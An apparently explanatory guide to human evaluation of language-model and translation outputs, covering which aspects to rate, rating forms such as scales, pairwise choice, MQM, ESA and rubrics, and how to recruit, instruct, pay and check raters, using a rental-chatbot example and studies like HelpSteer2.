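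Suppose 98% of one chatbot's answers and 99% of another's are free of grammatical errors. In a test with 300 answers from each, that difference of three answers could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 2,300 answers from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few people choosing a chatbot would care enough about grammar to pay for that. It makes more sense to drop the question, or to check a small sample occasionally in case an update makes the grammar worse.

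If the percentages were the same for harmlessness, the evaluator should instead keep the aspect, because one harmful answer in a hundred is a lot. The evaluator should then use prompts designed to provoke harm, as Thoppilan and colleagues did.

A ceiling also applies only to the prompts and users in the test, so DALL-E 2's English results don't show that matching the description had stopped being a problem. A high score can still leave room for improvement. Lee and colleagues had people rate the realism of both real photographs and generated images. The photographs averaged 4.48 out of 5 and no model scored above 3, so the models had plenty of room to improve. Human work is not always a good standard, though. LaMDA's replies were more interesting than those of crowdworkers, but the crowdworkers had little training and no financial incentive to be interesting.

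To find out whether an aspect is missing, the evaluator can try to write a bad output that would score well on all the existing ones, as "I don't know" did on sensibleness. For example, a reply to the tenant that explains the clause, gives 31 May as the earliest date, confirms that email is fine and is easy to read would do well on the first four questions in the table above. But suppose it doesn't mention that the tenant must give notice by the end of March to leave on that date. A tenant who waits until 5 April will have to pay rent until 30 June. The question about usefulness would probably reveal the omission, if raters said they would give notice in April. The evaluator could then add a direct question about whether the reply mentions any deadline the tenant needs to know.

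### What each extra aspect costs

How much work another aspect adds depends mostly on whether raters have to read or look up anything new. In the LaMDA evaluation, five crowdworkers read each of 1,477 responses and could judge sensibleness, specificity and interestingness together, for a total of 7,385 readings. Safety and groundedness each needed separate prompts. With three crowdworkers per response, safety added 4,374 readings and groundedness 2,352, together nearly doubling the total. Checking claims against sources also takes longer than reading casual conversation.

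Thoppilan and colleagues saved some work by skipping questions. If a rater did not find a response sensible, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting for that rater, and a response that wasn't specific counted as not interesting. As a result, the three scores are not independent, and a model that makes less sense will also tend to score lower on interestingness.

For the rental chatbot, suppose three raters each judge the same 1,000 answers. A question about tone might take ten seconds per answer, or about eight hours in all. A question that requires five minutes of checking a legal source would take 250 hours. A better way to save money than cutting the tone question is to ask the legal question about only a sample of the answers, or only about those that make a legal claim.

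### Whether a standard list fits a particular use

Standard lists may leave out aspects specific to a particular use. QCET's makers set out to describe what researchers already measure, which may not be what users need. They also deliberately left out efficiency and social, legal and ethical matters, such as bias and the responsible treatment of users. An evaluator of the rental chatbot who relied on QCET alone would have no question about safety. When Yang and colleagues tried to fit the aspects from their papers into QCET, they had to add six new ones. Thoppilan and colleagues found their general list insufficient when they gave LaMDA particular roles, such as teaching, so they added helpfulness and whether the replies suited the role.

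Belz and colleagues reply that anyone can add to the taxonomy and that it has needed few additions so far. The 120 recent papers they examined contained 455 evaluations but only 19 new aspects, nearly all of which came from automatic scores. Six additions after more than 3,000 papers is also not many. This is decent evidence that QCET covers what researchers measure. It is much weaker evidence that QCET covers what a letting agent or a hospital needs, since it comes entirely from research papers.

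Howcroft and colleagues did not intend their 71 aspects as a ready-made list, and Belz and colleagues also start from what the system will be used for when they show how to plan an evaluation. In their example, a system condenses descriptions of holiday accommodation into a few highlights. A company might first say in its own words that it wants good language, the main selling points, no mistakes and a certain length, and only then look for aspects that match.

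The phrase "the main selling points" contains three requirements. The text should include the important attractions, present them clearly and leave out anything that isn't an attraction, such as a long distance from the city centre. The system's developers asked about informativeness and clarity, which cover the first two fairly well, but did not check the third separately. QCET has an entry that would fit the third, for whether an output is of the right kind at all, but someone who knows what holidaymakers dislike has to notice the problem before anyone can look it up there.

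## Choosing how raters record each judgement

Once the evaluator has chosen an aspect, raters need a way to record their judgement of it. They can rate each output on a scale, answer a yes-or-no question, pick the better of two outputs, mark the faulty passages or check the output against a list written for that prompt. For the rental answer, the five forms might look like this:

| Form | What the rater does | Resulting number for a model | Aspects it suits |
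|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled scale | Rates clarity from 1 to 5 | Average rating | Those that come in degrees, such as clarity |
| Yes-or-no question | Says whether the reply deals with email | Share of yes answers | Those with a clear test, such as whether a point is present |
| Pairwise comparison | Reads the reply beside another chatbot's and picks the one with the better tone | Win rate, or a Bradley–Terry strength | Those that are hard to put a number on, such as tone |
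| Error marking | Highlights "10 May" and marks it as serious | Weighted sum of errors | Those whose faults have a place in the text, such as correctness and grammar |
| Rubric for this prompt | Checks whether the reply gives 31 May, mentions email and so on | Share of the available points | Content that an expert can list in advance |

Each form has a drawback. The labels on a scale can easily mix two aspects. On one scale for translations, a 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, while a 2 means that significant parts of the meaning are missing and the grammar may be poor. A translation in flawless English that gets the meaning wrong has no obvious place on this scale. A yes-or-no question can't record a partial success. A comparison shows which output is better but not whether either is good, so one chatbot can win on correctness even if both give a wrong date.

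### Scales, yes-or-no answers and comparisons

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, tried four forms on the same texts. They had four language models answer a question about a passage from their organisation's intranet, and picked a good and a bad answer from each. Raters judged the eight answers for honesty and comprehensibility, and on three of the forms also for eight narrower aspects, such as correctness and fluency. Five people used each form, and all 20 also gave spoken and written comments.

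| Form | Average session | Estimated cost of comparing the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | €169 |
| Yes, no or "I don't know" | 33 minutes | €2,492 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | €2,179 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | €3,673 |

Pairwise comparison took longest because eight texts make 28 pairs. With ten aspects, each rater made 280 choices, compared with 80 ratings on the scale. Three of the five raters called the work tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Evaluators can avoid much of this work by using only some of the pairs.

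The session times are more trustworthy than the costs, which depend mainly on how many raters each form would need for a statistically reliable result. Popp and colleagues estimate 32 for the scale and 382 for yes-or-no answers. They based these estimates on the differences observed with five people per form, so a larger study could easily change them. It makes sense that the scale would need fewer raters, though, because a five-point rating carries more information than a yes or no.

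GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral last with every form. Between them, Luminous Base ranked above Llama 2 in pairwise comparison but below it with the other three forms. With so few raters and answers, this difference could be due to chance.

The participants' comments reveal problems that don't appear in the numbers. Two of the five people who answered yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true". Nine of the 20 participants found honesty hard to judge, partly because they would have needed to know what the writer intended. A different answer format wouldn't have helped them, because the difficulty came from the aspect's name and definition.

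Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that people agreed about as much when they rated two outputs separately as when they chose between them. Many developers prefer comparisons because they expect more agreement. In the study, students rated the quality of each reply in 720 pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same replies side by side. Two students judged each pair. Their chance-corrected agreement on which reply was better was 0.40 when they chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from the ratings.

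In 40% of cases, a student's direct choice also differed from the one implied by that student's own ratings, and in 12% it was the opposite. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one form didn't in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two forms measure related but different things. That may be partly because the instructions didn't define "quality", so a student might have thought of safety when rating one reply and of style when comparing two.

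A smaller experiment seems to favour comparison. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. Ratings from different people correlated at 0.65 on average, and any two people made the same pairwise choice 95% of the time. Comparisons were also faster. But each form had only ten questions, and in at least eight of the ten pairs, earlier raters had scored the captions 1.9 or more points apart on a five-point scale. Differences that large are easy to see, and the models an evaluator needs help choosing between are usually much closer in quality.

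### MQM: adding up errors

The evidence on error marking is better in machine translation, because researchers have repeatedly tried different forms on the same translations. Most of these translations come from WMT, an annual conference that runs a public competition for translation systems.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the rater highlights every error in a translation and gives each one a category and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used five main categories: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale, which covers things like date and name formats. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a personal preference. Each mark then costs a fixed number of points:

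| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Whole segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so each segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25.

Suppose a landlord's letter says in German that notice must reach the landlord by 31 March at the latest. A system translates this as "The cancellation must arrive at the landlord on 31 March at the earliest", with a stray space before the full stop. A rater might mark four errors:

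- "at the earliest": accuracy, major, 5 points
- "cancellation" instead of "notice": terminology, minor, 1 point
- "arrive at the landlord": style, minor, 1 point
- the stray space: fluency (punctuation), minor, 0.1 points

The total is 7.1. If two other raters' marks total 6 and 5, the segment's score is the average of the three totals, about 6.0. The system's score is the average of its segments' scores.

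The evaluator can also add up the errors in each category separately, which gives a score for each aspect from a single reading. In the English–German part of the study, the eTranslation system ranked first of the seven machine systems on fluency but fourth on accuracy. The full score hides such differences because accuracy errors dominate it. Ranking the systems by accuracy alone gave almost the same order as the full score.

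Researchers choose the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5, which gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. That choice doesn't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one. Five clumsy phrases lower the score as much as one wrong deadline, though a tenant would probably much prefer the clumsy phrases.

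The researchers compared MQM with the 0-to-6 scale for meaning and grammar described above. One group of professional translators used MQM, a different group used the scale, and crowdworkers also used the scale. Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers did not. For Chinese–English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. For English–German, the crowdworkers' average scores for the ten translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages on the same scale ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

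So professionals using a simple scale ranked the systems in almost the same order as they did with MQM. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still better at separating close systems, and point to two Chinese–English systems only 0.04 points apart on the scale. However, MQM scores cover a wider range. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations' published averages, the gap between those two systems was 9% on the scale and 12% under MQM, which is only a small improvement. The stronger reason to use MQM is that it shows developers which errors to fix.

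### ESA: marking errors, then giving a score

MQM takes time and requires trained raters. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler form in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). The rater highlights each error as major or minor, without assigning a category, and uses a special tag for anything the translation leaves out. The rater then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Only this score counts towards a system's average. The marks are mainly meant to make the rater look closely before scoring.

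A rater who scores a segment directly can consider things that a formula based on marked errors leaves out. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb for entering data. The mistake affected two separate words, so the rater marked it twice, and it would have been penalized twice under MQM's weights. The rater could see that it was a single mistake and gave the sentence 70. A sum of errors also tends to grow with the length of the segment, while a score from 0 to 100 does not.

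Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with MQM on 13 English–German translations of the same texts, using WMT's earlier MQM ratings as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as the standard. Raters typically spent 34 seconds on a segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM raters also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA rating cost roughly a third as much as an MQM rating.

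The evidence on consistency is more mixed. The researchers had the same raters repeat their work two months later and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores in two ways. ESA had the higher correlation on one measure (0.40 to 0.19) and MQM on the other (0.21 to 0.15). With MQM, only 29% of the errors overlapped with ones the same rater had marked before, and only 12% also had the same category and severity. Scores for separate categories therefore need many segments to be reliable.

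The researchers also planted nonsense in some translations, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but highlighted the nonsense only 56% of the time. The figures for MQM raters were 78% and 76%. Many ESA raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without highlighting it. ESA's scores can therefore be sound even when its marks are incomplete, but an evaluator shouldn't treat the marks as a full list of errors. The score also has the usual weakness of an overall score.

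### Showing several translations at once

If two translations contain the same error and a rater marks it in only one, the comparison is unfair. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how often this happens. Professional translators marked errors using MQM on one translation at a time, did the same on two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, so differences in skill can't explain the results.

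| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors marked in both, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Agreement between raters, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

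When raters saw one translation at a time, they often missed an error in one that they marked in the other. This probably explains why ordinary MQM had so few ties, since an oversight makes two equally good translations look different. All three forms still ranked the systems in nearly the same order, because oversights tend to cancel out over many segments. Song and colleagues estimate that the plain choice costs about a third less than MQM, so it is a good way to rank systems when nobody needs to know what was wrong. The translators did the ordinary MQM ratings in 2023 and the others in 2024, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

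*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ESA. Raters see several translations of a document in columns, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The instructions describe what the scores mean. For example, 65 to 80 means the translation needs light proofreading, and 25 to 40 means it needs a major rewrite.

The researchers first tested the new instructions and scale with only one translation on the screen. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same English–Japanese translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Raters took slightly longer but also found more errors. In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten translations of each document, with one to four on the screen:

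| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 seconds | 1.9 | 20 points |
| 2 | 55 seconds | 1.3 | 19 points |
| 3 | 54 seconds | 1.5 | 17 points |
| 4 | 59 seconds | 1.6 | 19 points |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which saved 31% of the time and gave the best agreement. Some of that saving came from raters marking fewer errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. The results don't show whether raters stopped marking doubtful cases once they saw the same phrase in every translation, or looked less closely at each one.

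Raters could also score a mediocre translation lower when they see better ones nearby. The researchers found that this effect was small, about half a point out of 100 on average. It hardly matters when the best and worst systems are about 20 points apart, but it could decide the order of two nearly equal systems. The researchers mixed the translations at random, which spreads the effect over all the systems.

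### RATE, and how much depends on the rater

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form called RATE, which, unlike the forms above, has raters score accuracy and fluency separately. Raters first mark errors in ten categories, plus "other", and give each error a severity from 1 (debatable) to 5 (critical). They then give the segment two scores from 0 to 100, one for accuracy (faithfulness to the original) and one for fluency (how natural and grammatical it sounds).

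Thirteen professional translators used RATE to score eight English–Russian translations of texts from WMT's 2024 competition for accuracy and fluency. The human translation and the best machine system, Dubformer, both averaged 83.9 across the two scores, so a single score would have shown a tie. But Dubformer scored higher on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8), and the human translator scored higher on fluency (87.1 to 84.1). Claude 3.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on fluency.

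Popov and colleagues also compared RATE's marks with the ESA marks that WMT had collected for the same translations. RATE raters caught 90% of the errors in WMT's ratings, while WMT's raters caught only 21% of the errors in RATE's. The 21% is strikingly low, but the 90% is somewhat inflated. The calculation treats a segment as fully covered if WMT's raters marked nothing in it, and they marked only 0.65 errors per segment. If half the segments had no marks, RATE raters would have caught about 80% of the errors in the rest. RATE raters also marked seven times as many passages, so some of their marks would have matched WMT's by chance.

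The new form may not explain this gap. The study also had a control group of native Russian speakers with advanced English, who used ESA and did not need a degree or experience in translation.

| Raters | Form | Errors per segment | Share of RATE's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | ESA | 0.65 | 21% |
| Control group | ESA | 3.34 | 52% |
| Professional translators | RATE | 4.66 | – |

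WMT's raters and the control group used essentially the same form, and switching from the first group to the second accounts for about two thirds of the difference in the number of errors. The remaining third combines the effect of RATE with that of the translators' greater skill and time, and nobody can separate the two effects because no group used both forms. The form's share may well be small. When two members of the control group judged the same translations with the same form, their marks overlapped by only 59%, not far above the 52% in the table.

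Unlike WMT's raters, the control group also had extra examples of errors in Russian and saw all eight translations together. Seeing several translations probably doesn't explain why they marked five times as many errors, since raters in the Contrastive ESA experiment marked fewer when they saw more than one. The time they spent is a more likely cause. The control group spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each translation of a segment, and the RATE translators spent more than six. Popov and colleagues give 34 seconds for WMT, although that figure seems to come from the earlier English–German experiment.

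In that earlier experiment too, changing the raters affected the error counts far more than changing the form did. WMT's MQM raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment, about six times the 0.53 that the new MQM raters marked on the same translations. Both groups had experience with MQM, though they used different software. The new ESA group, which used a different form, marked 0.45, almost the same as the new MQM group.

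An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on good raters with enough time before refining the exact form. But the form still limits what the ratings can show. Even with highly skilled raters, a single score would not have shown that the human translator and Dubformer had different strengths.

Error marking is harder to apply to a chatbot's replies than to translations. A translator marking errors can compare each phrase with the original, but a rater may have no source at hand for checking a chatbot's claims. The rater can't highlight the missing reply about email, so would need something like ESA's special tag. A reply may be useless even if every sentence is correct, for example if a chatbot explains the clause to a tenant who needed urgent advice about an eviction.

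Cost matters too, because the alternative is often no human evaluation. In *Pearmut*, a paper about software for running human evaluations, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from leading 2025 conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

### Rubrics written for one prompt

A rubric for a single prompt suits cases where an expert can say in advance what a good answer contains. HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots handle conversations about health, has a separate rubric for each conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 different criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication and other aspects. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. An LLM judge checks the replies against the criteria, but a person could use the same rubrics.

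A lawyer might write this rubric for the tenant's question:

| Criterion | Points | Rental answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 31 May as the earliest leaving date | 5 | No |
| Says that the tenant can give notice by email | 3 | No |
| Says that notice must be given by the end of March to leave on that date | 3 | No |
| Explains that the tenant has to give two months' notice | 2 | Yes |

The rental answer earns 2 of the rubric's 13 points, or 15%. It averaged 3.5 out of 5 when a rater judged it on four general aspects. The rubric is stricter because it focuses on what this tenant needs to know and gives no credit for clear writing.

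The main advantage of the rubric is that raters no longer have to work out what a complete or correct answer would be. Checking for "31 May" requires no legal training, so the lawyer only has to write the rubric once. The same rubric can be used for any number of chatbots, although someone still has to read each reply. Developers can also see exactly what a reply left out, which they can't tell from a completeness score of 3.

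Writing a rubric for each question takes a lot of time. If each one took ten minutes, 1,000 tenancy questions would need 167 hours of a lawyer's time, and any new question would need a new rubric. A definition of clarity, by contrast, works for every question. HealthBench partly solves this problem with 34 criteria that evaluators can use in many conversations. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as referring someone to emergency care, and were validated by several physicians.

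A rubric also misses errors its author did not foresee. A reply could earn all 13 points and then warn the tenant, falsely, that leaving early is a crime. A general question such as "Does the reply contain any other serious error?" would catch this. If the author's idea of a good reply is too narrow, the rubric may also penalise a chatbot for sensibly asking whether the tenant has already given notice.

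Even specific criteria leave room for disagreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts and LLM judges checked the same outputs against rubrics. When the experts said an output failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the judges were stricter overall and failed outputs that the experts had passed. The paper suggests that the two groups differed over criteria that an output only partly met, which also bothered Fraunhofer's raters. For example, "about two months from now, at the end of the month" arguably meets the criterion about 31 May. The rubric's author can split such a criterion in two or say in advance what counts as meeting it.

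Using more criteria doesn't necessarily make models easier to tell apart. *Prosa* (2026) compared rubrics with overall scores, using three LLM judges to rate chatbot replies in 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking was 2.24 points with overall scores and 2.22 with rubrics. The rubric gap grew to 3.26 only after the researchers cut the criteria from 12,920 to 8,408 by removing trivial ones, on which models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. All three judges then ranked all 16 models in the same order. For a release decision, however, the developer should keep any easy criterion that concerns safety, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

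Points from different prompts are also hard to add up, because one prompt's rubric may be mostly about facts while another's is mostly about tone. To get a score for each aspect, the author has to label every criterion with the aspect it belongs to. Some aspects will then have too few criteria for a reliable score. For the tenancy chatbot, it would be simpler to use rubrics for correctness and completeness and have raters judge clarity on an ordinary scale.

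## Recruiting, training and checking raters

In the translation experiments, the choice of raters and the time they took affected the error counts more than the exact design of the form did. An evaluator therefore has to find people who can judge the aspects on the form, and few people can judge them all. A tenant can say whether the rental answer is clear but probably not whether it is legally correct, while a lawyer's legal knowledge may make it harder to judge whether a tenant would find it clear.

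### Who can judge which aspect

| Raters | Aspects they suit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Clarity to people like them, tone, satisfaction | Can't see errors in subjects they don't know |
| Crowdworkers with short instructions | Faults visible on the page, such as repetition or an unanswered question | Rarely have time to look anything up, and may trust a confident tone |
| Trained raters | Aspects with detailed rules, such as the severity of translation errors | May learn the evaluator's preferences in place of users' |
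| Specialists | Correctness and risk in their own field | May misjudge what laypeople understand |

Raters from outside a community, including experts, can misjudge text written by or for its members. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers that deal with data labelling, cites research on simplified texts in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand. It also cites a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago, where student raters saw less aggression than community members did. Community members with no formal qualifications may therefore be the best judges of whether a post is threatening.

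Some researchers leave out tasks that their raters lack the expertise to judge. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of chatbot responses for NVIDIA and removed prompts that contained code because their raters weren't programmers. This avoids bad ratings but leaves the dataset with no ratings of code.

Another solution is to split the aspects between judges. In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 20 expert raters judge 30 AI-generated explanations of school science and mathematics problems on seven aspects, such as teaching quality and the layout of diagrams. An LLM judge scored the same seven aspects and, using a reference solution, an eighth that the experts didn't rate, correctness and completeness. This division is reasonable when an answer key exists. But the experts' ratings were meant to check the LLM judge, and they can't do that for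 the eighth aspect.

Splitting the aspects between two groups of raters adds reading time. A lawyer who has already read a reply could rate its clarity in a few more seconds, while a tenant would have to read it from the beginning. The extra time is probably worthwhile for the rental chatbot, since lawyers are poor judges of what confuses tenants. For a tool that drafts contracts for law firms, the same lawyers could rate both aspects.

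### Instructions and practice

Good instructions describe each point on the scale and show rated examples. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames the condition on a tainted body and soul. On a scale from 0 to 4, the response gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, and it fails a separate safety check. A rater who has seen this example knows to score correctness and coherence separately.

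Other examples settle questions on which reasonable people could disagree. In one, a user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) go further: raters who consider two responses tied must slightly prefer the shorter one. Such rules make raters agree more, but part of that agreement only shows that they know the rule. If users prefer longer answers, the tie-breaking rule makes the ratings less valid.

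Practice rounds show whether raters have understood the instructions. In *HELPSTEER*, the first paper in NVIDIA's series, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a screening process that included an English assessment and a training course ending with a test on 35 sample responses. A test this short can catch people who have misunderstood the task, but it can't rank the others precisely. On any one aspect, a rater who matches the reference rating 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 23 to 33 out of 35 by chance.

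Practice doesn't remove differences in taste. In *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 51 professional designers rated 1,395 web pages on eight aspects, including colour, layout and typography. They first studied 40 example pages, one for each point of the five-point scale on each aspect, but their chance-corrected agreement still ranged only from 0.33 to 0.43. All of them saw the examples, so the study can't show how much the examples helped. Averaging ratings did make them more reliable. The estimated reliability of a single designer's rating was also 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the aspect, compared with 0.60 to 0.69 for the average of three designers' ratings.

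### Working conditions and checks

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an output, since a famous name could influence them. To compare models trained on the HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues had 12 volunteers rank three unlabelled responses, shown in random order. Even without a label, a chatbot may name itself in its response. HelpSteer2's raters skipped any prompt that asked about the assistant's identity, which removes the most obvious clue.

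Randomising the order of responses matters because position may affect judgement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. Randomising the order for each rater would rule out the difference in models as an explanation.

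Long sessions make raters tired and careless. The 12 volunteers each judged only 20 prompts. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to make the work less demanding. The web designers each judged far more, about 82 pages on average, or 656 ratings. An evaluator can test for fatigue by showing some early outputs again near the end and comparing the two sets of ratings.

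Pay should cover the time raters need to follow the instructions. Payment per item rewards speed, so if checking a legal claim takes five minutes and the fee covers only one, most raters will skip the check. It is safer to time a few careful raters in a trial and base the fee on how long they take. Wang and colleagues report that their vendor, Scale AI, based pay on the project, the skills required and local living costs, but they don't give a rate.

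Evaluators also need a way to find raters who aren't trying. Seven of the 51 web designers gave every page the same extreme score, 1 or 5, on every aspect, and Deng and colleagues removed all their ratings. The designers were professionals with at least three years' experience, so qualifications don't guarantee effort.

Detecting less obvious carelessness requires attention checks, which are items with a known answer. A check can be an instruction hidden in the text or a deliberately damaged output, like the translation with "squirrels" in it. The evaluator should allow some failures, because the ESA raters lowered the score for such damage only 86% of the time. If every rater had that success rate on each of five independent checks, excluding anyone who failed even one would remove 53% of them. Attention checks also don't measure competence, since a tenant who reads carefully can pass them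 all without knowing the law.

### Raters who use AI

A rater can now paste an output into a chatbot and copy the chatbot's judgement. Most of the evidence so far concerns written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The survey didn't measure how many workers use language models, but the paper cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

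The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak clues. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Thirty-one had taken precautions, most often warnings or attention checks, and ten of them had disabled copying and pasting. These precautions evidently didn't stop everyone, but the survey can't show how often they work because its question about precautions covered only studies where researchers had noticed the problem. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning may even give workers the idea of using AI.

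None of these figures covers ratings on a scale. Clicking a number takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters have less reason to cheat on simple aspects, but they have more reason when an aspect requires them to read a long answer and check facts. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a number has no writing style to examine. High agreement wouldn't rule it out, since three raters who consult the same chatbot will probably agree well, and the evaluator will then have one chatbot's opinion instead of three people's. If the evaluator uses these ratings to test an LLM judge, the judge may look better than it is.

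HelpSteer3-Preference's rules encourage raters to search the web but forbid them to use language models. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce when search engines display AI-written summaries. The evaluator can ask raters to name the passage or source behind a low rating, and let them admit to using AI without losing pay. An evaluator with enough budget can also supervise the sessions, which is safer still.

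Some evaluations use AI to assist the raters. In the image evaluation by Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the objects that each image should contain, and raters marked any that were missing or distorted. This saves time, but Munir and colleagues report that people tend to accept a model's plausible suggestion when disagreeing takes more work. Raters may therefore miss an object that Gemini left off the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the LLM judge in that image evaluation, so the human and automatic evaluations weren't fully independent.

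### The HelpSteer2 collection

HelpSteer2 is unusually well documented, and it shows what a large collection involves. NVIDIA wanted ratings for training reward models. More than 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Each prompt got two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 raters, all in the United States, rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five aspects:

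- helpfulness, which served as the overall score
- correctness, including completeness
- coherence, including clarity
- complexity, from language a child could follow to an expert's
- verbosity, from terse to long-winded

The original HelpSteer had used about 200 raters and only one per response. The new procedure had more stages:

1. At least three people rated each response. Each person rated both responses to a prompt, one after the other, so that the two scores would be consistent.
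2. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response.
3. NVIDIA kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most.
4. At least two people reviewed each set of ratings. Scale AI also removed the work of raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.
5. NVIDIA dropped a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the data.

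Responses had an average of 3.41 raters each. If every response had either three or five, about one in five needed two more raters. During the collection, NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified the instructions, for example on whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence.

Agreement rose on every aspect. The agreement coefficient in this table gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. The last two columns show how closely each aspect's ratings followed the helpfulness ratings.

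| Aspect | Agreement at first | After clearer rules, review and filtering | After dropping disputed prompts | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Same, original HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 | 0.853 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 | 0.635 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 | 0.236 |
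| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 | 0.256 |

Coherence had the lowest agreement at first and remained almost the lowest. Most responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, and agreement coefficients tend to be low when outputs hardly differ. Wang and colleagues think this is also why coherence now predicted helpfulness less well and correctness predicted it better. Verbosity correlated only weakly with helpfulness, which suited NVIDIA because it didn't want its models to learn that longer answers are better.

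The final dataset contains 21,362 rated responses but leaves out about half of the ratings people produced. Keeping three raters out of an average of 3.41 and then dropping a tenth of the data would remove only about a fifth of the ratings. Most of the other losses presumably came from the reviews and from discarding all the ratings of some raters, in some cases because they disagreed with others too often.

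### Why agreement rises when dissent is removed

If five raters answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, at least three will always give the same answer. An evaluator who keeps only the three who agree most will report perfect agreement, even though the answers contain no information. HelpSteer2's filtering was much milder, since most responses had only three raters to begin with, but it also inflates measured agreement.

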